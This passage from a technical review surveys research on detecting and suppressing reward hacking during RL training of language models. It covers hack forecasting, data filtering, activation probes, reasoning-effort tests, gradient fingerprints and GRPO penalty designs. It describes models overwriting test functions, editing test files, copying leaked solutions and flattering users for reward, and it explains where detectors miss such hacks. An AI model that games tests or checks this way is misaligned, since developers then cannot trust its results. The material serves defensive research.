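Deng and colleagues forecast the onset of hacking from smaller runs instead, since a model's initial hack rate did not determine it. Their simulator, SimHack, stores three probabilities for each training problem: that an answer is correct, a hack or something else. At each step it draws imaginary rollouts from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, the update is

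new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

Both α and β depend on the rollouts just drawn, which SimHack weights by a version of GRPO's advantage. The α term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. A hack on one problem can make hacking on others more likely, and SimHack learns the size of these effects from real runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and predicted the onset of reward hacking for Qwen3-4B under eight combinations of learning rate, problem order and number of rollouts. The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average, about half the gap between two sets of five real runs, and the rank correlation was 0.85. One combination had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never took over and every run received the final step as its onset. Without that combination, the average error is about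 12.9%.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model takes about 49, so SimHack begins to save computing time at the third combination. This comparison excludes the computing time needed to measure the initial probabilities, for which Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. That is about a million answers, ten times as many as a 400-step run generates.

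They also used SimHack to choose four orders in which to present the problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four simpler ones, though one of the simpler orders put the most hack-prone problems first, which may exaggerate the benefit. Starting with easy problems led to hacking sooner than many alternatives, perhaps because correct answers became scarce near the end. A better order only delays hacking, and the simulator can predict only hacks that a detector has already labelled in the smaller runs.

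### Removing hacks from fine-tuning data

Developers can also remove hacks from the fine-tuning data before training. When Khalifa and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown-Code, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of the conditions they compared. The other conditions included penalties during training and prompts that forbade editing the tests.

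The filter has to use the reference check, because selecting answers by the training test keeps all the successful hacks.

Filtering also needs far fewer checks than monitoring the training run. Khalifa and colleagues had 15,599 answers to filter, and each needed only one check. Their reinforcement learning made five passes through up to 4,000 problems with eight rollouts each, so checking every rollout would take up to 160,000 checks. Ten runs would take up to 1.6 million, whereas a developer can filter the data once and reuse it in all ten. Rajan's audit of 400 answers from Open-SWE-Traces cost $2.51. At that rate, filtering would cost roughly $98, and checking every rollout in one training run would cost up to about $1,000.

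In Countdown-Code, the saving is trivial because a simple file comparison is enough. It matters more when each check requires running a large project's tests or paying for an LLM judge.

Filtering cannot stop a model from discovering an exploit during reinforcement learning, as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did on Countdown-Code and Qwen3-4B did on LeetCode. It may also miss data that influences hacking. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, found that documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can make a model hack more or less often.

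## Detectors that read activations, gradients and reasoning effort

A model can discover an exploit during reinforcement learning even if its fine-tuning data is clean, so developers also need a check that runs on the rollouts. Code rules and LLM judges examine only what the model wrote, while some detectors use the model's activations, the gradient that an answer produces, or the amount of reasoning the model needed to pass. These detectors are harder to build than a text search, so they are worth having only if they catch hacks that a reader of the answer would miss.

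Papers report the accuracy of these detectors with several metrics. Recall is the share of hacks the detector flags, the false positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are hacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random hack higher than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the detection results in this section come from fixed sets of answers. Accuracy can drop once a model trains against the detector, whether the detector is a probe used as a penalty or a signal like the "shortcut direction" that Wu and Tang find in the activations.

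### Probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it to a probability:

P(hack) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and w and b are fitted to labelled answers. Training a probe takes little compute because the model's own weights do not change.

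The probe has to turn the activations from an answer's hundreds of tokens into one score. Averaging them can obscure the few lines that replace a grader when the rest of the solution is long. Wong and colleagues tried probes on the average and on the last token alone, and found that the scores depended too much on the answer's length. They switched to an attention probe, in which a small neural network processes each token's activation and learned weights determine how much each token counts. They trained one at each of five layers of Qwen3-4B and kept the best, at layer 22 of 36.

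The researchers trained their first probe on LeetCode answers from the untrained model and from three models that had learned to overwrite run_tests(). On 1,577 other answers, it had an AUC of 0.983, with recall and precision both at 92%. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the probe's layer by its score on the same answers. Four LLM judges scored between 0.82 and 0.91 on this test, but their prompt did not describe the loophole, whereas the probe was trained on many examples of it.

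The second probe learned from general examples of deception and flattery, none of which involved overwriting a grader. Its AUC on LeetCode answers was 0.84. Wong and colleagues set its threshold for a chosen false positive rate on the general data, but the rate on LeetCode was often quite different:

| False positive rate intended | False positive rate on LeetCode | Recall on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
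| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

A developer using this probe on a new task would therefore need some labelled answers from that task, at least to set the threshold.

The time a probe adds depends mostly on how the software gets the activations. In *Steering RL Training*, recording them took roughly 0.4 extra GPU-seconds per rollout. Jiang and colleagues avoid most of this by reading the activations that Qwen3-8B already computes while generating an answer. Their detector adds 8 milliseconds per answer, which would be about 13 minutes for 100,000 rollouts.

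The detector adds up four scores. The first comes from 88 linear probes on averaged and last-token activations at 22 layers. The second is the average of the eight highest token scores, so that a short suspicious passage still counts in a long answer. The third is based on averages over stretches of 32 tokens. The fourth uses 22 features of the finished code and tests instead of activations, such as whether the code contains values from the visible tests.

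The combined detector had an AUC of 0.997 when Jiang and colleagues compared attempted hacks with honest answers to the same problem. Comparing answers within a problem prevents a detector from scoring well by recognizing which problems are easy to hack. In cross-validation, the combined detector did better than any of its parts, so the activations add something to the file features. They cannot add much where the model can edit the tests, because almost every attempted hack there changed the test file.

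The choice of labels mattered more than the design of the probe. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors with only successful hacks as positive examples and failed attempts as negative ones, the detectors learned to recognize success instead of cheating. Their AUC for attempted hacks on problems with editable tests was between 0.133 and 0.650, where guessing would give 0.5. Detectors trained with all attempts as positive examples scored 0.962 to 0.998.

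Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) face a different labelling problem in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters on ordinary instructions, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. Their detector passes each activation through a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts it into a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A linear classifier then estimates the probability of reward hacking at each token, and the detector flags the answer if the average over tokens and layers is at least 0.5.

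For the models trained on mixtures, F1 against GPT-4o's verdicts ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. But the classifier's training labels recorded only which model had written the text, not whether a particular answer was a hack, so the classifier could have learned the style of one fine-tuning dataset. The signal also appeared early in the Llama model's reasoning but late in the Qwen model's, so a monitor that stops reading early might work for Llama and fail for Qwen.

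### Measuring reasoning effort

If an exploit is easier than the task, a model that uses it should be able to pass before it has done much reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which is unrelated to Deshpande and colleagues' TRACE benchmark of coding transcripts.

The test takes a prompt and the model's written reasoning, and works as follows:

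1. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Score the forced answers with the training test. For mathematics, the researchers sample five answers per cut and take the share that pass. For code, they sample one program and take the share of tests that it passes.
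4. Plot the score against the percentage of reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose a model's forced answers pass 0%, 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the time when it keeps none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its reasoning. The area under the curve of pass rate against the share of reasoning kept is about 0.28. If the rates are 80%, 100%, 100%, 100% and 100%, the area is about 0.98, which suggests that the model had a passing answer almost from the start. The detector flags an answer when its area exceeds the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

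The test requires many extra answers, though it works without labelled hacks, a second model or a reference check. Ten cuts with five samples each would mean 50 extra answers per rollout. That is tolerable when the answer is a number but takes a lot of compute when each answer is a program that also has to run.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and programming problems and trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models on them. In one mathematics set, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. To identify the true hacks among answers that used the disguised number, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

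With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the disguised answer, the reasoning-effort test reached an F1 close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter judge that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. When the prompt for a programming task contained a full solution that the model was told not to use, the test scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter judge scored less than 0.1. The model had copied the solution and written a plausible explanation around it.

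The test can also help with auditing. Wang, Joshi and colleagues sorted answers into two groups by score and asked an LLM how the groups differed. The LLM identified the disguised answers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had already told it in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question.

Honest answers to easy problems and lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can also pass early. A model that has learned to keep writing reasoning after it has found the answer will get higher scores even when it is honest. The most serious restriction for small models is that the method needs reasoning to cut short. The researchers left Qwen2.5-1.5B out of one programming comparison because its hack was to skip the reasoning, and Wong and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off in their LeetCode experiments.

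### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the same disguised answers and leaked solutions but looks at gradients. The gradient of an answer describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that answer more probable. The paper's method, GRIFT, assumes that a hack and an honest solution would push the weights in different directions even if the two texts look alike.

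A full gradient has billions of entries, so GRIFT shrinks it in three steps. It first selects the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer before, and attaches a small set of extra weights to each. It then computes the gradient for those extra weights only. Finally, it multiplies that gradient by a fixed random matrix to get 1,024 numbers, which it scales to unit length and uses as the answer's fingerprint.

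A clustering algorithm called k-means divides the fingerprints into two groups. Someone then reads the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group and decides which group consists of hacks. In the experiments, GPT-5.3 did this reading. The score of an answer depends on its squared distances to the two centres:

score = exp(−d_hack) / (exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_honest))

Each fingerprint requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so GRIFT needs much more compute than a probe that reuses existing activations. Wang, Pham and colleagues report an average of 2.82 minutes per answer. At that rate, the 256 rollouts of one training step would take 12 hours, so the figure probably covers a batch of answers. The relative speeds are more informative. Using the extra weights in only five selected layers made the method 3.6 times faster than using them in every layer, and about 43 times faster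 than computing full gradients.

GRIFT reached an F1 of about 0.8 on both programming problems and logic questions from a law-school admission test, compared with about 0.6 on both for the reasoning-effort test. The paper's reported improvement of over 25% is relative, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.75 would count as 25% although the difference is 0.15. The logic questions also use a broader definition of a hack, since they contain no planted loophole and a correct choice counts as a hack if GPT-5 judges the reasoning unsound.

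On the mathematics problems, F1 was 0.77 after five training steps and 0.67 after 15, then fell to 0.16 at step 20, when more than 90% of answers were hacks. K-means tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits the hacks in two when there are few honest answers. It would probably have the same problem early in a run, when hacks are very rare. A group labelled honest may also contain many hacks. On the programming problems, GPT-5.3 judged nearly all the answers it read from that group to be honest, but when the researchers swapped the hints, they found that only 55–59% of the group was honest.

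They also used GRIFT to choose data for rejection fine-tuning. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled answers to the training problems, kept those with the right final answer, removed suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives percentage accuracy on test problems. For mathematics and code, an answer counts only if the model does not depend on the hint.

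| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned on answers selected by reasoning effort | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned on answers selected by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | Not applicable |

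GRIFT did best on all three tasks, but it beat the reasoning-effort test by only about nine of 440 mathematics problems and seven of 230 logic questions, and each result seems to come from one run. The gain on code is more convincing, because the other two selections made the model worse on that task. Most of the benefit in mathematics came from stopping reinforcement learning in time, since even a random selection ended far above the 5.7% of the model that continued reinforcement learning.

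Wang, Pham and colleagues also tested activation-based detectors on the mathematics problems. Clustering the activations gave an F1 of 0.61 to 0.66 over the first 15 steps, and a linear probe trained on labelled answers stayed near 0.5. These results are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect probes of Jiang and colleagues. One explanation is that editing a test file looks different from solving a problem at almost every token, whereas a model that has seen the answer still writes ordinary mathematics.

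### When reading the answer is enough

A nearly perfect probe can still be useless. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the model had to evaluate sums such as 25 − 12 − 18, and a faulty checker also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this exploit until the prompt included the wrong value as a "previous attempt" and an example that copied it. Hacking then rose from 0% to 100% of answers in about five steps.

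A linear probe separated hacks from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998. But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every hack, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98, because the hack, adding everything, produces larger numbers. On the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer, the probe's AUC was only 0.565, too low for early warning.

A repeat of the experiment used a checker that also required several lines of working, to test whether the model would learn a better-disguised hack, but the model learned to do the arithmetic instead. This was one very small model with one seed, but it illustrates a general difficulty, which is that the first hacks a small model finds tend to be crude and therefore easy to see in the text.

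The same is true of the main environments for test manipulation. On LeetCode, a rule that looks for a new definition of run_tests() finds every attempted hack, because Wong and colleagues define an attempt that way. Their probe does slightly worse than this rule and requires far more resources. It is useful for research as a stand-in for detectors of hacks that nobody knows how to write a rule for. A file comparison is enough in Countdown-Code, and a list of allowed calls is the natural first check for library outsourcing. None of the detectors in this section has a published result on outsourcing.

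Internal signals could still help when an exploit leaves no fixed trace in the text. The disguised answer is one example, because the reasoning may look sound and the final answer is correct. Exploits that take some work are easier to see. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced a hint such as 12 with 3×3+3, the model had to calculate the answer in its reasoning, and the 72-billion-parameter judge could catch the exploit. Internal signals may therefore help a judge most with the simplest leaks.

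Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions with a reward that gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. A keyword search can't identify this kind of hack. A probe trained on labelled examples had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.694 for an LLM judge and 0.65 for a probe trained on general examples of flattery. The first probe's advantage therefore seems to come more from the labelled examples than from access to the activations, and an ordinary text classifier trained on the same labels might have done as well.

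This limits probes to cases where a developer can label some hacks, perhaps by running a resource-intensive reference check on a sample, but cannot describe them in a rule.

### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time if hacks are rare. Let r be its recall, f its false positive rate and p the share of rollouts that are hacks. Then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

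A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, close to Wong and colleagues' LeetCode probe, is much less precise when hacks are rare. If 1% of 1,000 rollouts are hacks, it catches nine of the ten but also flags about 50 of the 990 honest rollouts, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. If 25% are hacks, it catches 225 of the 250 and flags about 38 of the 750 honest rollouts, so about 86% of its flags are correct.

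| Share of rollouts that are hacks | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 79% | 99% |

The first row matches the rate at which Qwen3-4B attempted hacks before training on LeetCode, and the last row matches its hack rate after 200 steps. At the initial rate, the detector would raise about 13 false alarms per step of 256 rollouts, while a real attempt would occur once every four or five steps. The detector is therefore least reliable early in training, when GRPO reinforces a lone hack most strongly.

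Precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision at this stage. In Wong and colleagues' test, 92% of the probe's flags were correct because roughly 40% of the answers were hacks. If only 1% were hacks, about 14% of the flags would be correct at the same recall and false positive rate.

Raising the threshold helps only if the detector still catches enough hacks. If 1% of rollouts are hacks, a detector with 90% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for 90% of its flags to be right. A precise code rule can achieve that. At its strictest setting, Wong and colleagues' general deception probe had a false positive rate of 0.8% and missed 87% of the hacks.

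Low precision does less harm if a flag only leads to a second check. In the 1% example, the detector flags about 58 of 1,000 rollouts, including nine of the ten hacks. A developer can also run the detector only on answers that pass the training test, since only those can earn an undeserved reward. If 20% of rollouts are correct and 1% are hacks, hacks make up almost 5% of the passing answers, and precision rises from 15% to nearly half.

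## What reward a flagged answer should receive

When a lightweight verifier or reference check flags a rollout, the developer can have GRPO penalize it, discount it or screen it out. A penalty lowers its reward, usually to what a failed answer earns or below. A discount removes only part of the reward, so a hack still earns more than a failure. Screening drops the rollout from the update. To deter library outsourcing, Baronio and colleagues penalize a flagged GPU kernel by giving it zero reward, the same as an incorrect one, while Liu and colleagues screen out programs that leave nearly all the work to PyTorch.

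### One group of answers under each rule

Suppose a group of 16 LeetCode answers contains four hacks, which earn 3.5 each, and twelve failures, which compile and earn 0.5 each. The mean reward is 1.25, so each hack has a centered advantage (its reward minus the group's mean) of +2.25. The table shows what happens if the check flags all four hacks.

| Treatment of flagged hacks | Reward of each hack | Group mean | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
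|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Discount | 2.0 | 0.875 | +1.125 | −0.375 |
| Failure reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Screening | Dropped | 0.5 | None | 0 |
| Reflected penalty | −2.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

With the discount, GRPO still makes the hacks more likely, but only half as strongly. With either the failure reward or screening, the group has no effect on the model. To make the hacks less likely, their reward has to fall below 0.5.

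Li and colleagues derive a natural size for the penalty. Let a be the reward for passing, b the reward for failing and c the reward for a flagged hack. In a group of K answers, of which k are hacks and the rest are failures, each flagged hack has a centered advantage of

(c − b)(K − k) / K

An unflagged hack has the same advantage with a in place of c. For the flag to turn the push toward hacking into an equal push away from it, c − b must equal −(a − b), which gives

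c = 2b − a

The reflected penalty is as far below the failure reward as the passing reward is above it. For LeetCode, where the failure reward is 0.5 and the passing reward is 3.5, the penalty is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5.

If GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, the size of the penalty cancels out in a group like this one. Each hack gets an advantage of +1.68 for any reward c above 0.5 and −1.68 for any c below it. Reducing the reward to 2.0 therefore has no effect, and a reward of −0.25 works as well as −2.5. A reward of −0.25 also suppressed hacking in one LeetCode run by Li and colleagues, who checked only a third of the passing answers in that run.

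In most groups, the failures do not all earn the same reward. If four of the twelve failures do not compile and earn 0, the failure reward of 0.5 puts a caught hack above the group's mean of 0.375. After division by the standard deviation, its advantage is +0.56, so GRPO reinforces the hack. A reward of −2.5 prevents this because it is lower than any other reward in the group.

When some answers are correct, the failure reward and screening have different effects. With four hacks, two correct answers and ten failures, the failure reward gives each hack a centered advantage of −0.375, because the correct answers raise the mean. Screening still gives each hack an advantage of zero. The reflected penalty gives each hack −2.625, which more than reverses the +1.875 it would have had without a flag. To reverse the advantage exactly in a mixed group, the trainer must give each hack a reward of 2μ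 − a, where μ is the mean reward of the other answers. That reward is −1.5 in this example, and the trainer can compute it only after checking every passing answer.

A much larger penalty can make training worse. Consider a group with one flagged hack, three correct answers and twelve failures. After division by the standard deviation, a reward of −2.5 for the hack gives it an advantage of −2.25, each correct answer +1.75 and each failure −0.25. With a reward of −100, the hack gets −3.75, each correct answer +0.34 and each failure +0.23. The hack's advantage cannot fall below −3.75 in a group of 16, and training now reinforces each failure about two-thirds as strongly as each correct answer.

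### Penalty and screening with reliable flags

*Steering RL Training* compared penalties with screening on LeetCode, using Qwen3-4B, 200 training steps and three seeds for each method. The penalty of 3.0 cancelled the reward for passing the tests, so a flagged hack kept only the 0.5 that a failure earns, rather than receiving the reflected penalty.

Both methods worked when the flags came from the reference check. On the evaluation problems, about 0% of answers were hacks after training with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, compared with about 79% with neither method. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. The researchers did not expect this and have not tested an explanation. They suggest that models may write useless test functions even when there is no loophole, and that the penalty and screening may discourage this.

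Hacking rose under screening, even though no hack contributed to an update, because the flags covered only answers that overwrote run_tests() and failed the real tests. An answer that overwrote run_tests() but also solved the problem kept its full reward of 3.5, so training reinforced the overwriting along with the solution. On a problem the model cannot solve, the same habit produces a hack. Screening drops that hack, but nothing in the update discourages the habit, and attempted hacks became more common during these runs.

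A penalty at the failure reward also doesn't affect correct answers that overwrite the function. However, it gives hacks a negative advantage whenever their group contains a correct answer, and this seems to have been enough to keep hacking attempts low in the three runs.

Flagging every attempted hack would prevent the problem. On LeetCode, this only requires searching for a new definition of run_tests(). Similarly, Jiang and colleagues used the score from their detector of attempted hacks as a penalty in GRPO, and they report that this suppressed cheating.

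### Reversing a habit the model already has

Those experiments applied the penalty from the first step, when Qwen3-4B hardly ever hacked. Li and colleagues instead started with a model that had trained for 80 steps without any check and hacked in 24.2% of its rollouts. They trained it for 40 more steps with the reference check on every passing answer, and gave caught hacks either the failure reward of 0.5 or the reflected penalty of −2.5. The table shows hacks and attempted hacks as percentages of all rollouts in the last ten steps.

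| Seed | Hacks, failure reward | Attempts, failure reward | Hacks, reflected penalty | Attempts, reflected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.09 | 43.01 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 15.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In a run without checks, 53.40% of rollouts were hacks by the end and 98.28% were attempts. Compared with that run, the failure reward reduced hacking in every seed, but in one seed hacking ended close to its starting level even though the check caught every hack. The reflected penalty eliminated hacking in every run. It also eliminated nearly all attempts, although it applied only to hacks, presumably because penalizing a hack also makes its test-overwriting lines less likely in other answers.

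The stronger penalty did not visibly reduce the share of correct answers. Correct answers made up 43.9%, 39.1% and 35.2% of rollouts with the reflected penalty, and 40.8%, 39.8% and 32.5% with the failure reward.

Three seeds are enough to show that the failure reward is unreliable here, but not to estimate the average difference between it and the reflected penalty. The gap in attempts ranged from under 2 to about 43 percentage points. The runs also lasted only 40 steps, too few to tell whether the failure reward would eventually have removed the hacking, or whether the hacking would have returned under the reflected penalty.

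These results are compatible with the near-zero hacking in *Steering RL Training*. While hacks are rare, the failure reward only needs to avoid reinforcing them, because there is no established behavior to reverse. Once hacks are common, many groups contain only hacks and failures, and giving both the failure reward means those groups have little or no effect on the model. Training still reinforces correct answers that overwrite the test function. The two experiments also used different learning rates, so the later start may not fully explain the difference.

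Li and colleagues also tested the models on new problems of varying difficulty and found that attempts turned into hacks more often on harder problems. After training with the failure reward, models attempted a hack on 9.64% of answers to the easiest third of problems, but only 0.17% of answers were hacks. On the hardest third, attempts rose to 15.60% and hacks to 4.46%, so an audit that used only easy problems would have missed nearly all the hacking.

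### When flags are sometimes wrong

Lightweight verifiers miss some hacks, and penalizing the hacks they catch can raise the advantage of those they miss. If the check catches three of the four hacks in the first example and gives them the failure reward, the fourth becomes the only answer with a high reward. Its advantage, after division by the standard deviation, rises from 1.68 to 3.75. The four hacks' combined advantage still falls, from about 6.7 to 3.0, but it remains positive, so training continues to reinforce hacking.

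This weakness appeared in one of the LeetCode runs. To imitate a less accurate verifier, the researchers flipped 10% of the reference check's labels at random, so about one hack in ten escaped the penalty. After about 100 steps, roughly 20% of rollouts were hacks. Their average reward was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure received a reward of 0.5, so hacking was still rewarded more than failing. A penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1.

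If the verifier catches a share r of hacks, the average reward for a hack is r·c + (1 − r)·a. With the failure reward, this average exceeds b unless the verifier catches every hack. With the reflected penalty, it falls below b once the verifier catches more than half. These averages are only a rough guide, because GRPO compares answers within groups, but they show how many more hacks the verifier can miss when the penalty is larger.

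The larger penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. A lone correct answer in a group of 16 should have a centered advantage of +2.81. If the verifier wrongly flags it, that advantage drops to zero under the failure reward or screening. Under the reflected penalty, it drops to −2.81, which trains the model away from the group's only correct answer. Li and colleagues treat their check as error-free, so their results do not show how the reflected penalty performs with a noisy verifier.

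*Steering RL Training* tested five sources of flags: the reference check, the same check with 10% and with 30% of its labels flipped, a probe, and an LLM judge. Across these sources, there were 15 runs with a penalty and 15 with screening. The hacking rate ended above 20% in one penalty run and four screening runs. This difference could easily be chance, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

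The one failed penalty run was among the three with 10% of labels flipped, and those three averaged 15% hacks on the evaluation problems. The probe did better, although it was only about 80% accurate during training. No run that used the probe as a penalty learned to hack or produced more than three hacks in its roughly 51,000 rollouts. With so few hacks to miss, nearly all the probe's mistakes must have been false alarms. False alarms waste honest answers but don't reward hacks, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a verifier prevents hacking. The researchers suggest the probe may also have detected early signs of hacking.

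The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85–95% of hacks. Using it to penalize answers gave some protection against hacking, but using it for screening still let the model learn to hack in two of the three runs.

False alarms can also make screening fail. In one run with the probe, screening removed more than half of the rollouts. Correct answers were already scarce, so the few hacks that the probe missed had a large influence on each update, and hacking became the dominant behavior.

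Less accurate flags also made the models worse at programming. The correlation between a verifier's accuracy and the model's final score was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. At the same verifier accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 4.3 points). A possible explanation is that a penalty can train the model against a wrongly flagged solution, while screening only discards it.

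The results for probes and judges are provisional, because Wong and colleagues later got different results in runs with ten seeds and 400 steps. But the comparison of penalties and screening does not depend on LeetCode alone, because *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also includes the medical conversations in which Qwen3-4B earns partial credit for flattery. Its best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant rise in hacking.

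### Discounts in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues also discount the reward of flagged answers, but keep it above the failure reward. In their experiment, a correct answer earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a hack earns 1 − p. They call p a penalty and set it to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75.

Whether such a discount discourages hacking depends on the other answers in the group. With four correct answers and four hacks, even the smallest discount gives each hack a centered advantage of −0.125, because it receives less reward than the correct answers. If the other four answers are failures instead, each hack still has an advantage of +0.125 under the largest discount.

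The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on the data in which 1.2% of answers were hacks. Without a discount, this model went on to hack in most of its answers. All three discounts brought its hack rate below 20%, and larger discounts were more effective. The share of correct answers recovered and kept rising throughout training.

The model's skill at the puzzle probably explains why discounts were enough. It could solve about 78% of the puzzles after training on clean data, so many groups would have contained correct answers that earned more than the discounted hacks. The same discounts would probably be much less effective on LeetCode, where Qwen3-4B solved only about 20% of problems before training.

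Larger discounts in Countdown-Code training also reduced hard-coding of visible tests on other programming problems. Among answers that passed those tests, the HumanEval hack rate was 0.15 instead of 0.38, and the rate on LeetCode problems was 0.03 instead of 0.14. The HumanEval rate is still five times the original model's 0.03, so the discount did not fully undo the hacking the model had learned.

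Flagging took little compute because a file comparison finds every hack in Countdown-Code. Setting p to 1 would give hacks the failure reward, which amounts to training directly on the reference check.

HackFree-GRPO, a method in an anonymous 2026 ICLR submission, scores every rollout with a detector that stays fixed during training and uses the scores to discount and filter rollouts, according to Li and colleagues. The submission shows that a discounted hack can keep a positive advantage, which is a good reason to filter as well. The method centers advantages without dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing would cancel the effect of the discount in a group containing only equally discounted hacks and ordinary failures.

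### Penalties from a shortcut direction

A flag can be a score rather than a yes-or-no decision. Wu and Tang lower each reward according to how strongly the model's activations resemble those for text about taking shortcuts. Their method needs no labelled examples of reward hacking.

They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations outside programming. In one pair, a worker whose score depends on closing support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The researchers ran 60 of the pairs through the model and recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence, in layers 60–75% of the way through the model. The shortcut direction is the average difference:

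d = average of (h_shortcut − h_honest)

To score a rollout, they take the dot product of its activation and d, so a higher score means a closer match to the shortcut sentences. They describe taking the activation from the last token of the prompt, but all answers to a prompt share that token and would get the same score, so the activation presumably comes from the answer. On LeetCode rollouts, the score separated hacks from other answers with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57.

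Next, they convert the scores within each group to z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average. Answers at or below the average keep their reward. For the others, the researchers tried two formulas:

additive: new reward = r − α·z

multiplicative: new reward = r·(1 − α·σ(z))

σ again maps z to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO then computes advantages from the new rewards. Wu and Tang call the method advantage modification, although it changes the advantages only indirectly, through the rewards.

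The main experiments used α = 2. The table gives the hack rate and the percentage of LeetCode problems solved with the loophole closed.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Removing the shortcut direction while generating rollouts | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Additive formula | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
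| Penalty from an LLM judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Multiplicative formula | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Trained without the loophole | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The multiplicative formula also reduced hacking in Qwen3-4B from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised the share of problems the model solved from 11.5% to 20.1%. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced hacking from 75.2% to 16.0% and raised the share of problems solved from 14.0% to 24.5%.

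Wu and Tang argue that the multiplicative formula works better because it subtracts more from answers with higher rewards, while the additive formula subtracts the same amount from all answers with the same z. Another possible reason is that the additive formula can leave hacks with much more reward than failures when hacks are common. If the score perfectly separates four hacks from twelve failures, each hack has a z of about 1.7. The multiplicative formula with α = 2 then lowers its reward from 3.5 to about −2.4, close to the reflected penalty, and the additive formula lowers it to about 0. If half the answers are hacks, z is only about 1, and the multiplicative formula still lowers each hack's reward to about −1.6, but the additive formula lowers it only to 1.5, well above the reward for a failure.

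The same calculation is consistent with the results of the test of different penalty strengths. With α = 1, the multiplicative formula gives a hack at least the failure reward in both examples, and 84.0% of Phi-4-mini's answers were hacks. With α = 2, 24.9% were hacks, and stronger penalties brought little further improvement.

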